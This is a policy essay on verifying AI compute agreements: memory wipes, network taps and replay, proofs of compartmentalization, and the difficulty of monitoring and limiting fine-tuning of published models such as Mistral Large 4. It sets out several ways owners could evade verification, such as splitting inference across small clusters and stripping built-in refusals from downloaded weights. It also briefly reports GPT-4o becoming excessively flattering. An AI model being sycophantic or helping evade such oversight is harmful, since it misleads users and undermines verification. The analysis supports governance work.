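A wipe erases everything in a rack's memory, after which the owner may reload only approved files. If wipes come often enough, a rack can't build up a new model from small changes. Proving that a wipe happened is difficult when the verifier doesn't trust the machine.

*Memory Wipes*, by the engineering firm Amodo Design, describes the firm's tests of one solution. The verifier sends a short random seed. The machine uses the seed to calculate a long series of numbers, each depending on earlier ones, and fills its memory with them. The verifier then asks for the numbers at randomly chosen locations and allows one millisecond for each reply. Amodo Design calculates that its processor can perform 40,900 of the necessary operations in that time, while reconstructing a missing number would take at least 65,536. The machine must therefore have stored the numbers to reply in time,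 which leaves no room in its memory for a secret model.

Amodo Design first ran the method on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of memory along with an attached drive. It then timed the calculations on a server with H200 chips. From these timings it estimates that wiping the working memory of a GB200 tray, one of the drawers in a rack, would take 43 minutes. Disks take much longer. A one-terabyte drive took about an hour and a half to fill, so a system with 15 terabytes could need over 24 hours unless its drives can be filled in parallel. The 24-hour figure is an extrapolation from one drive, and Amodo Design hasn't yet wiped a full rack. One remedy would be to keep the disks outside the racks.

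The forum post would require wipes every few minutes, which seems stricter than its example justifies. In the example, the owner uploads a 3 GB piece of a new model at 100 KB/s. This takes more than eight hours, so a wipe every few hours would interrupt it. Wipes would have to come every minute or so only if developers learned to divide a leading model into pieces of about 5 MB, and according to the post, no known work has done this. A terabyte of new weights would take more than a day to upload at a cap of 10 MB/s, so one wipe a day would be enough. That wipe would take 43 minutes, only 3% of the rack's time. Compressed or partial updates would arrive sooner and require more frequent wipes.

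The post also says that a wipe must cover more than 99.99% of memory, because a small model could remain in the rest. Amodo Design expects to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped. If that is the total for a whole rack with about 19 TB of chip memory, it just meets the requirement. But the 1 GiB figure is a target for future work, and a rack can store data in many places, including the memory in network switches and spare capacity on solid-state drives that the computer normally can't address.

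### Network taps and replay

A network tap records the data leaving a rack, whereas a cap only limits the amount. The verifier can then check whether the declared model would have produced the recorded outputs. Cankaya's working draft from MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how rival states might do this with existing equipment.

In Cankaya's design, taps on the cables copy the traffic and hash it. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the owner must load the matching inputs and outputs and the model into an evaluation room with no outside connection. Machines there repeat the computation and report whether the result matches. Each side uses chips it has made itself, and the two sides' machines check each other's results, so neither side has to trust the other's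 hardware.

As in Shavit's inspections of chips, a small sample is enough because the verifier needs to find only one violation and the owner can't know in advance where it will look. If the verifier replays one computation in a thousand, an owner who fakes a single answer will almost certainly go undetected. Faking 3,000 answers leaves about a 5% chance of escaping (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and a useful amount of secret work would require faking far more.

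The equipment should be fairly cheap where the data centre connects to the outside world. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya puts its initial cost at less than 0.01% of the data centre's. Traffic between the machines inside is much heavier and more expensive to record. If a training run spanned several data centres, recording all the traffic between them would be expensive too. One suggestion in the forum discussion of Cankaya's draft is to tap the optical fibres that carry traffic in and out of each cluster but sample them at random, so that the owner can't predict which link the verifier will check, or when. Cankaya's goal is for the whole system, including the replay machines, to cost less than 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

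As with Shavit's transcripts, honestly reported computations don't always repeat exactly, because chips may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a commercial service that avoids this problem by fixing the software and the type of chip, so that a checker can repeat any disputed answer exactly. A large company with several kinds of chip and constantly changing software would find this harder.

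Sources disagree about how much an evader could hide among the honest mismatches. The forum post puts the error rate of current prototypes at 1% and infers that an owner could take 1% of a rack's outputs from a secret model without arousing suspicion. A reader objects in a reply that the 1% applies to individual tokens. About ten tokens would fail to match in a genuine answer of a thousand tokens, but many more would fail if the answer came from a different model, so the verifier could expose it by checking whole answers. The reader seems right, although an owner might still hide a little information in the choice of a few tokens.

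The post suggests relying on replay alone only if the hidden share of traffic is below 0.01%. It extrapolates this threshold from a study in which reinforcement learning started to suffer when developers kept only a sixteenth of the practice answers. The post assumes that keeping one in 10,000 would make it unworkable. As an alternative, it proposes calculating how much memory or computation the declared inference needed and checking that this is more than 95% of what the rack has.

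Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo Design, have built physical prototypes of network taps. When the post was written, its author knew of no demonstration of replay, wipes or memory accounting at the level required, but later became more hopeful and added that replay and memory accounting were probably workable. Even a working system would produce some false alarms. Cankaya warns that the agreement may collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as cheating, but that the threat of detection stops deterring cheating if an owner can blame any mismatch on a malfunction.

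### Checking computations without reading the code

Replay shows that a particular program produced a particular output. The verifier must still decide whether that program was training a model. Reading the code would help, but the owner may regard it as a trade secret, and a dishonest owner could disguise it.

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes a test that doesn't require reading the code. A data centre's work is compartmentalised if its traffic can be divided into pairs of small inputs and small outputs, where each output can be produced from its input and files fixed in advance with little computation. Inference has this property naturally, since each conversation is separate from the others.

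For DeepSeek's V4, for example, a conversation of a million tokens is about 2 MB of data and takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the inference formula. Pre-training used 33 trillion tokens, or about 66 TB, and took 100 million times as much computation. The developer could divide the run into steps as small as a conversation, but each step starts from weights that the previous step changed, so those weights would have to count as part of the input. At one byte each, they come to 1.6 TB, 800,000 times the size of the conversation.

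The replay can therefore run on machines the owner controls. The verifier compares hashes and checks the amount of computation and the size of each input and output, without seeing the weights or the code. Reuter and colleagues argue that no data centre could pass their tests while doing a frontier training run, even with an algorithm designed to evade them. The argument applies only to runs on that scale, and a small fine-tuning job that changes few weights might fit within the limits.

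Zero-knowledge proofs would hide even more. An owner can use one to prove to a verifier that a hidden set of weights, identified by its hash, produced a given output, without revealing anything else about the weights. Researchers have demonstrated this for inference, but it is slow. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) describes the fastest existing system, which takes up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. The system proves a version of the calculation that uses simpler arithmetic than the chips do. For training, Baker and colleagues estimate that a proof takes about 500,000 times as much computation as the original calculation.

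Random sampling makes even this overhead less prohibitive. If proofs of inference had about the same overhead and the owner set aside 0.1% of its computing power for them, it could prove one token in every 500 million. The owner could then expect to get roughly 500 million false tokens past the verifier before being caught. That is about a gigabyte of text, far too little to hold the weights of a large model but five times the text in a 100-million-token fine-tuning job. The real overhead could be much higher, because a proof for one token may also have to cover all the text before it.

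Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to use the technique to check declared training runs. The developer would record hashes of intermediate results during training, repeat selected steps on ordinary chips when challenged, and prove only that samples of the results agree with the hashes. They estimate that this would add about 2–10% to the cost of training, mostly because the chips' calculations would have to be exactly repeatable. They expect a usable prototype in about three years, but list thirteen unsolved problems and haven't yet measured the complete system. The first version would not work for mixture-of-experts models such as V4.

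### Permitted weights and published models

Wipes and replay both depend on knowing which models a rack may run. The simplest way to specify these models is a list of permitted weights, which contains the hash of every approved model file. In one of Cankaya's examples, a model must pass a standard set of tests before it joins the list, even if a company uses it only internally.

The list also solves a problem with bandwidth caps. Loading a large model onto a rack exceeds any useful cap, so the rules must make an exception for it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that the owner first load the file onto a server the verifier trusts, which would check that the file is on the list and then pass it on. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* raises the more drastic possibility of building the weights into a chip's circuits, so that the chip could run only specific models.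 The list has to name allowed files, because a list of forbidden ones would be easy to get round by changing a single weight, which gives the file a new hash but leaves the model's behaviour almost the same.

Publication should make this kind of checking easier. To replay a closed model's answers, the verifier needs either access to weights that the company wants to keep secret or an elaborate way to do without them. Lucid Computing gives this as a reason to prefer its own design, which involves no replay. With a published model, the verifier can download the file, calculate the hash and replay the answers on its own machines without exposing any of the developer's secrets. This argument is an inference from how replay works and does not appear in any of the verification proposals above. The closest published statement is in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes a way for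 customers to check a company that fine-tunes models for them and notes that access to the weights "makes verification strictly easier".

Customers' conversations are still confidential, so the verifier couldn't simply take them away and replay them. The data centre's software may also be secret, even if the model isn't. And many customers want modified versions of published models. Each version run on a monitored rack would need its own entry on the list and, under a rule like Cankaya's, its own tests.

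### Accounts of how companies use their computing power

A less intrusive option is for companies to publish what they use their chips for. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose this as a way to slow AI development without stopping it. In one of their examples, a company reduces the share of its computing power used to improve AI capabilities from 66% to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers.

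Each company would first log every job on its chips, with the chip-hours used and details such as the user, the model and the data. It would then convert the chip-hours to a common unit and classify the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand. Research that makes models more capable would count as capabilities work, and so would inference that supports it, such as generating training data. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen want companies to be legally liable for false reports, for instance by having to include the figures in their financial disclosures.

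The records would be incomplete because some customers have contracts under which the company keeps no copy of their conversations. For those customers, the auditor could see how many tokens they used but not the text. The boundary between capabilities work and other research is also unclear, which gives staff an incentive to classify doubtful jobs favourably, even if nobody sets out to deceive.

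Dean and Larsen themselves consider the basic version "not sufficiently robust to verify an AI slowdown". They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to evade the rules. That would be accurate enough to show a reduction from 66% to 20%, but much less useful for ruling out a secret training run. If the 6% is a share of a company's total, it would have been about 100,000 H100-equivalents at OpenAI in December 2025, enough to repeat the pre-training of V4 more than 30 times in 90 days. Cankaya also expects that checking only the balance between training and inference won't be enough to catch covert development.

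Dean and Larsen are particularly worried that a company could move work to computers outside the accounts. Every method of monitoring a data centre has this problem, because a cap, wipe or tap covers only the machines the verifier has attached it to. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which describes a device that records all traffic in and out of a data centre, treats preventing undeclared computing as "fully outside of the scope". If a monitored company runs a published model, a verifier may be able to check every answer that leaves its racks, but the same file can also be running on a server elsewhere without leaving any trace in the company's hashes or logs.

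## Running a published model: what a verifier can and cannot see

None of the schemes described so far would find that server. Shavit deliberately leaves copied weights out of his scheme, which covers only specialised data-centre chips. He was writing about models trained in violation of an agreement, where the violator would be the source of the copies. Publishing a model creates the same problem for the verifier without any violation, because the developer distributes the copies.

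The treaty that MIRI proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has a similar limit because it concentrates on preventing dangerous training. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, governments would have to control inference too, which "would require more invasive measures". The same applies to a model that could do much of the work of AI research, because it could find more efficient algorithms that make up for a shortage of chips. Both plans therefore depend on stopping a dangerous model before anyone trains it.

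### What it takes to run one copy

A recent release shows how little hardware a large published model needs. The French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. According to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk'*, the company had trained it on 4,000 Nvidia chips for about two months. The model has about 1.05 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion of them for each token. (Some sources give 52 billion, a count that includes the layers that turn text into numbers and back. The difference is too small to affect the estimates below.)

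Running the model requires enough memory for all 1.05 trillion weights, including the inactive ones, because the next token may use different blocks. The weights take up 1,050 GB at 8 bits (one byte) each, and 525 GB at 4 bits. Users can compress them further by storing each weight even less precisely. Unsloth, a company that makes software for running models locally, lists ten compressed versions in its guide *Mistral Large 4*. These files average more bits per weight than their names imply, so they are somewhat larger than the simple calculation suggests.

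| Version | File size | Average bits per weight | Same top choice of token as the original | Example of hardware with enough memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1,115 GB | 8.5 | – | 16 H100s (1,280 GB) |
| 4-bit | 605 GB | 4.6 | 97.8% | 8 H100s (640 GB) |
| 2-bit | 378 GB | 2.9 | 95.6% | One Apple Mac Studio with 512 GB |
| 1-bit | 233 GB | 1.8 | 90.6% | One Mac Studio with 256 GB |

MIRI would require owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of memory, and all four versions fit within that limit. The owner of 16 H100s could run the 8-bit version without registering them.

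Compression degrades the model's output. The fourth column gives Unsloth's measurements of how often the compressed model and the original rank the same token first. At 1 bit, the top-ranked tokens match only 90.6% of the time. One different token early in a long answer can change everything after it, so the smallest version may do much worse at long tasks than this figure suggests.

Even so, the model runs on a desktop computer. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) reports that staff at Hugging Face ran it on a single Mac with 512 GB of memory, at about 15 tokens a second. The Mac can hold a more compressed version of the model, but not the official 4-bit file, which is about 610 GB and for which Mistral recommends four of Nvidia's newer data-centre chips. Lautier means the official file when he writes in *Mistral Large 4* that no Mac can run the model.

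A desktop can do this because serving a single user takes little calculation. To produce each token, the computer reads the active weights from memory, and how fast it reads them usually determines how fast it produces tokens. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) describes running Muse Spark Open, a published model with 816 billion parameters, on four linked Mac Studios. They produced more than 36 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. In Apple's tests with smaller models, one of these computers drew about 300 watts at its peak. Four would draw about as much as an electric heater, so nobody could detect them from an electricity bill.

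These computers are still expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio* puts the price of a Mac Studio with 256 GB of memory at about $12,300. An ordinary gaming computer has 16–32 GB and can't usefully run Mistral Large 4, according to Spider's Web. For the largest published models, "modest hardware" currently means a desktop that a small business or a keen hobbyist could buy.

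It is unclear how MIRI's memory limit would apply to such machines. If a Mac's memory counted as accelerator memory, the owner of four 512 GB Macs in one room would have to register them, since together they have 2,048 GB. The owner of two would not have to register, even though two can hold the official 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4.

### Looking for one server among ten million chips

Suppose someone runs the 4-bit version on a server with eight H100s, and the world has 10 million AI chips, all registered. Inspectors who choose chips at random would need to examine about a quarter of them, or 2.5 million, to have a 90% chance of examining at least one of the eight. The probability of missing all eight would then be about (3/4)⁸, or 10%. (Shavit's formula gives 2.9 million inspections, because it allows inspectors to pick the same chip more than once.) Shavit guesses that an inspector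 could examine 1,000 chips a year, so 2.5 million inspections would take 2,500 inspectors one year.

The run that trained the model would have been far easier to find. It used 4,000 chips, so among the same 10 million chips, about 5,800 random inspections would give a 90% chance of reaching at least one chip used in the run. Finding the single server takes more than 400 times as many inspections.

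Even 2.5 million inspections might find nothing, because an inspected chip may have run the model without saving a record of it. At Shavit's average of one snapshot per chip every ten days, a server that runs the model for six hours has only about an 18% chance of saving any snapshot in that time. More frequent snapshots would raise that chance but interrupt every other user's work more often.

A snapshot would also reveal very little, because it would contain part of a model that many people run legally. If a rule bans training a certain kind of model, the forbidden weights are themselves the evidence. But the evidence that someone used a model for cyberattacks is in the user's requests and the model's actions, which Shavit's chips don't record.

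### Monitoring personal computers

A government could try to enforce rules on use by putting monitoring software on every computer powerful enough to run a dangerous model. Shavit objects to such surveillance on ethical grounds. He also regards his scheme's inability to detect small-scale training as a protection, because an authoritarian government could not use the scheme to control ordinary computing.

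Scher and colleagues reach a similar view by considering a different problem. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If this continued, consumer computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and consider it "certainly not morally desirable" to do so. Their treaty would instead restrict research that makes training more efficient, which they believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do. Watching those people is less intrusive than watching everyone with a computer. However, restricting their research would not stop people from running a model that already exists and runs on a desktop.

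Someone who thought that one copy of a model could cause a pandemic might still accept the surveillance. Scher and colleagues defend their treaty by pointing out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research. But software that only compared files with a list of forbidden hashes would miss any altered copy, so it would have to examine the computer's calculations or read what the user typed. A person planning an attack could remove the software or use a computer that never goes online, so it would mostly monitor people who had no reason to avoid it.

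Developers of published models present this lack of control as an advantage. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* quotes Pierre Stock, a Mistral executive, who says publication guarantees that nobody can cut off access, because that is much harder once copies of the weights are all over the internet. His colleague Guillaume Lample adds that some customers could not get enough access to closed models to defend themselves against cyberattacks. A hospital or ministry that depends on a model has good reason to want a copy that no foreign company can switch off, but that copy is also out of any verifier's reach.

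### How much a small cluster can do

Large-scale use is easier to detect, because each additional user requires more computing. Here a "copy" means one conversation or one automated agent working independently. A cluster loads the weights once and uses them for many copies at the same time. The number of copies it can serve, counting only arithmetic, is:

copies = (operations per second × utilisation) / (2 × N × tokens per second for each copy)

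MIRI gives the combined speed of 16 H100s as 15,840 trillion operations a second. At 30% utilisation, they could run Mistral Large 4, which has 49 billion active parameters, at about 48,500 tokens a second. That is enough for about 1,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each. Serving 100,000 copies would take about 1,650 H100s, roughly a hundred times the registration limit. They would draw about 2.6 megawatts at the rate of Amazon's data centre in Indiana.

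Memory limits reduce these numbers, often by a lot. Besides the weights, the cluster has to store intermediate results for every conversation, and these grow with the length of the text. In Apple's tests, Mistral Medium 3.5, a smaller model with 128 GB of weights (128 billion at one byte each), took up 158 GB when processing a text of 65,536 tokens. Qwen 3.8, with 54 GB of weights, took up 68 GB. A long conversation therefore needed roughly 14–30 GB on top of the weights.

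With the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 loaded, 16 H100s have about 675 GB of memory left. If each conversation needs as much memory as in Apple's tests, they can hold 22 to 48 long conversations at once, or a thousand short ones of about 1,000 tokens each. This estimate is rough, because Mistral Large 4 may store its intermediate results more compactly than the two models in those tests, but it suggests that an unregistered cluster of this size could run only a few dozen agents at once on long programming tasks.

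The effect is just as large for mass use. A hundred thousand agents with 65,536 tokens each would need 1.4–3 million GB for their intermediate results alone, which is the memory of about 18,000 to 38,000 H100s. This is more than ten times as many chips as the arithmetic would suggest. A site of that size would need tens of megawatts, and an agreement that requires clusters to be registered would have a good chance of detecting it.

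An evader could split inference among many small sites much more easily than training. About a hundred clusters of 16 H100s, which would together cost around $50 million at 2025 prices, could serve nearly 100,000 short conversations. Matching Grok 4's training compute in 90 days would take about 10,000 such clusters. MIRI's draft would count the hundred sites as one cluster, but inspectors would have little traffic between them to use as proof that they were connected. Long tasks would require 2,000 to 4,500 sites, based on the memory figures, which would mean many more people who might report them.

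### Harm from one copy and harm from many

How much a verifier loses when a model is published depends on how many copies a harmful use needs.

A cyberattack can need very little computing power. Shavit's main example of a dangerous model is one that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities on its own, which criminals could use for ransomware. News.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that Mistral concedes its model could make real attacks easier. At 15 tokens a second, the Mac in Hugging Face's test would write about 1.3 million tokens a day. A Mistral chart of programming tests shows the leading published models using millions of tokens per task on average, although in tasks of this kind much of that is text the model reads. An attacker with a single target can wait the hours or days a desktop might take to finish one such task.

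Advice on making a biological weapon would take even less computing, perhaps a few long conversations. The obstacles there are the limits of the model's knowledge and of the person's laboratory skills, and an inspector can't judge either from the number of chips someone owns.

Frauds that involve chatting with victims operate on a scale between running one copy of a model and mass use. Each conversation is short, so by the estimate above, a gang with 16 H100s could hold about a thousand conversations at once without having to register its cluster.

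Scher and colleagues list mass surveillance as one of the risks, and it requires processing a great deal of text. Suppose a government wants a model to read the messages of 10 million people, each of whom sends and receives 5,000 tokens a day. The model must process about 580,000 tokens a second. With Mistral Large 4, this would take about 190 H100s at 30% utilisation, well above the registration limit.

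But a government could use a smaller model to sort messages. One version of Google's Gemma 4 has 26 billion parameters and activates about 4 billion for each token. It would need about 16 H100s for the same job, right at the limit. It may also be capable enough. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026), a blogger's test of Gemma 4 on a laptop, found that all three sizes of the model extracted at least 39 of 40 facts from ordinary sentences. The verifier can therefore see large-scale use only if it needs a large model, and less of it will need one as small models improve.

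Automating AI research probably needs the largest models. People running a secret project would want many agents working for long periods, and would need more chips to run the experiments the agents designed. Inspectors who monitor large clusters have a reasonable chance of noticing this much computing, but they would still have to find out what the agents were working on.

### What hosting companies and cloud providers can observe

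Most people who use a large published model won't buy the hardware to run it. Many will pay a company that runs the model and charges for each token. That company has much the same control over its users as the developer of a closed model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers of closed models can also check who their customers are. A company hosting a published model could do the same if it wanted to or if the law required it.

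The licence for Mistral Large 4 may make its hosts easier to find. People may modify the model and use it commercially, but News.at reports that anyone who offers it to others as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral. Mistral should therefore have a list of the companies that host the model legally. Lautier names Microsoft as the first large cloud company to offer it. A government that wanted hosts to check their customers could start with Mistral's list, but would not find hosts that ignore the licence that way.

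A customer's bill is a simple indicator of large-scale use. Mistral charges $2.10 per million tokens the model generates. One copy generating 50 tokens a second continuously would cost about $9 a day, which no host would notice. A hundred thousand copies would cost about $900,000 a day. A host could reasonably ask a customer spending that much what the tokens were for, and it could look at the requests unless it had promised not to keep them.

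Other users rent chips from a cloud provider and load the model themselves. The provider knows who is paying and how many chips they use, and can measure the power and network traffic. It doesn't normally see the requests, because they go directly to the customer's own software. Using eight chips for an afternoon would look like any other small job. Customer checks could keep out people on a sanctions list and lead the provider to question an unknown company that suddenly wanted 1,650 H100s. A customer could avoid those questions by splitting the order among several providers, unless the providers compared their records.

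Before publication, Mistral offered its model only through its own servers, and Journal du Net reported that the company would monitor access and block malicious requests automatically. Security companies and government bodies had a separate channel where they could test the model's hacking abilities more thoroughly. After publication, anyone could download the weights and run the model at home without going through either channel. The model's built-in refusals remain, but anyone with the weights can remove them.

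Download counts give a rough idea of how widely a model has spread, but not of who uses it. One company may download the same file many times, and one download can supply any number of computers. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's published model gpt-oss-120b was downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. They compare it with GPT-4o, a closed model. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version for everyone. It could not have done this for copies of gpt-oss-120b that people had already downloaded.

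### How soon dangerous abilities reach these machines

A published model's abilities limit how dangerous it can be, so the verifier's problem depends partly on how far published models trail closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the gap at about four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put it at four to seven months for cyber tasks. Casper and colleagues give a gap of six to twelve months, based on research from 2024 and 2025. The gap may have narrowed since then, but these estimates don't prove it because they use different measures.

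A few months can still make a noticeable difference in quality. Mistral published blind comparisons of programming work in which graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, to Mistral Large 4 on 78% of tasks. Mistral Large 4 did at least as well as each of the three published models in the comparison.

The gap gives governments a warning period. If a test finds that a new closed model can carry out serious cyberattacks, they have perhaps four to seven months before a published model can do the same. They could use that time to repair vulnerable software or decide what developers must do before publishing. But these estimates describe models' general performance or their results on a set of tasks. A particular dangerous ability could appear sooner, especially if a developer concentrates on it. Mistral gave its model three more weeks of reinforcement learning between the preview and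 publication, and its score on one set of programming tasks rose from 28% to 41%.

Once the weights are published, the model can soon run on an expensive desktop. Unsloth thanks Mistral for "day zero access" to the model, which suggests that compressed versions were ready almost as soon as the official ones, and Spider's Web was already reporting on the Mac test in November. Adding a few weeks to the gap for cyber tasks gives a rough estimate of five to eight months between when a closed model first shows such an ability and when a computer costing somewhat more than $12,000 can run a model that has it. Hardware is also improving. Apple's latest desktop chip reads from memory and produces text about one and a half times as fast as the previous one.

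It is harder to say when the same abilities will reach ordinary laptops. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* tested three sizes of Gemma 4 on up to 138 small tasks, using a laptop with 36 GB of memory. On the 87 tasks that all three attempted, each passed between 80 and 84. The largest wrote ten out of ten short programs correctly in 51 seconds. When allowed to write private notes before answering, it took 14 minutes and got only five right. The smallest never got more than three of six regular expressions (compact patterns for searching text) right. This was one person's test of routine work, and it included no hacking or biology. It is good evidence that laptops can now do useful office and programming work, but very weak evidence about whether they can do dangerous work.

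Lautier reports that Mistral plans to release a family of smaller models, including one for laptops, within a month, though Mistral has not given their sizes. A developer can make such a model through distillation or fine-tuning instead of training it entirely from scratch.

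## Developing a published model further with little compute

Anyone who downloads a published model can also train it further. They start with everything the developer's training run produced, so a rule based only on detecting large training runs may miss them.

Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, for example, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. They also calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster their treaty leaves unregistered, could perform 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days with 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation. At that speed, repeating the original training run would take about ten years, but fine-tuning the published model for a week would produce a model with a total training compute of 5.01 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only 0.2% more than the original.

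With 10²² FLOP, a developer can fine-tune a model with as many active parameters as DeepSeek's V4 on about 34 billion tokens. The same amount of compute is enough for about 20 billion tokens of reinforcement learning, or two million practice answers of 10,000 tokens each, using the method that takes ten operations per parameter and token.

### Three ways to count

A rule could count only the new compute, add it to the compute already used to develop the published model, or measure it as a share of that earlier compute. The table applies each of these methods to four jobs.

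| Job | New compute only | Inherited plus new | New as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning V4 on 100 million tokens | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.0003% |
| 10²² FLOP on gpt-oss-120B | 10²² FLOP | 5.01 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.2% |
| 10²³ FLOP on gpt-oss-120B | 10²³ FLOP | 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2% |
| 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on gpt-oss-120B | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 40% |

Suppose the training threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP. If only new compute counts, the first three jobs are legal, however much they improve the model. This rule is the easiest to check, because a verifier who finds the chips can measure the work they did without knowing the model's history. It also mainly affects people with a lot of hardware. But it treats a week of training on gpt-oss-120B the same as a week of training on a model with random weights, which would end up far less capable.

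Adding the inherited compute corrects this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, similarly recommends that a model's training compute include all computation that directly contributed to updating its parameters, with specific exceptions.

If this rule limited what people may do, however, it would forbid all four jobs. It would forbid even a single training step on gpt-oss-120B, because the model was over the threshold when OpenAI published it. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. A hospital would break the law by training one of the published ones on its own terminology.

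Nobody could enforce such a ban on small machines. The first job in the table would take 16 H100s about half an hour at the speed above, if they had enough memory, and the chance of an inspection during that time is negligible. Inspectors could enforce the ban in registered clusters, but this would give people a reason to fine-tune elsewhere. A government therefore has to accept low-compute improvements it can't control if it limits only new compute, or outlaw many small jobs it can't find if it also counts inherited compute.

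The third rule, which sets the limit as a share of the original model's training compute, avoids banning small jobs. With a limit of one-third, only the last job in the table is over. But the limit rises with the amount of compute the original developer used. If xAI published Grok 4, which was trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit would be about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Someone could then use 17 times V4's pre-training compute to improve Grok 4 without exceeding it.

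A government could judge a modified model by what it can do instead of counting the computing power used to make it. Scher and colleagues would prefer limits on capability but point out that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. Testing the model afterwards would work only if the person who modified it handed it over.

### The EU's one-third guideline

The European Union uses a share of the original model's training compute as the threshold at which someone who modifies another company's model takes on a developer's legal duties. The rule is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act. The Commission's website still offered that version in May 2026.

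In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) regards a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For gpt-oss-120B, a third of the training compute is about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take 16 H100s more than three years.

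The guidelines justify a relative limit by the cost of fine-tuning. Training on a given amount of text takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed number of FLOP would allow much less fine-tuning of large models than of small ones. This is clear from the training formula. If the original developer trained N parameters on D tokens, and the modifier trains the same parameters on M tokens, the criterion is:

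6 × N × M > (6 × N × D) / 3, which simplifies to M > D / 3

The number of parameters cancels out, as the Commission intended, so the modifier must train on more than a third as much text as the original developer. V4 was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its modifier would have to train on more than 11 trillion. But if two models are the same size and one was trained on twice as much text, a modifier may use twice as much compute on that one. The guidelines' argument about cost doesn't explain this difference, since a given fine-tuning job costs the same on both.

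If the modifier can't know or estimate the original compute, the guidelines instead set the limit at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original counts as a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, so gpt-oss-120B, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁴, would normally fall into the second group. A modifier who couldn't estimate its training compute would have a limit of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a fiftieth of the limit for one who could. This difference matters for published models because someone who downloads a model can see its parameter count N but not the number of training tokens D.

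The guidelines use a different count to decide whether a model itself has passed 10²⁵ FLOP. This count includes the compute that trained any existing weights the developer started from. V4's pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so, leaving aside DeepSeek's own later training, another 4 × 10²³ would take the total above 10²⁵. An outside company that did this work would have used only 4% of the original compute, so it would not become the provider under the one-third criterion and would have no duty to notify the Commission that a model had passed the threshold.

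The Commission also treats later training differently depending on who does it. It considers any later training by the original developer part of the same model's life and adds its compute to the total. When Mistral gave Large 4 three more weeks of reinforcement learning, all of that compute counted towards Mistral's model. If another company had done the same training on the published weights, it would have become a provider only if it had passed the one-third mark.

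According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the criterion keeps most people who fine-tune models free of a provider's obligations, and those who meet it need only document their own changes. The duties are heavier if the original was a model with systemic risk, because the modified model then counts as one too. The Commission didn't design the criterion to catch evaders. According to the Commission's guidelines, few modifications currently meet the criterion, and it is mainly forward-looking. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

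The rule seems a reasonable way to protect small companies from paperwork. It would be much less useful in a treaty between rivals, because nearly all the fine-tuning that an unregistered cluster can do falls far below the one-third threshold.

### Fine-tuning in MIRI's draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts new compute but sets a lower limit for further training of existing models. It defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, so fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both qualify. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and limits post-training, which is training after the initial pre-training, to 10²³ FLOP. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training.

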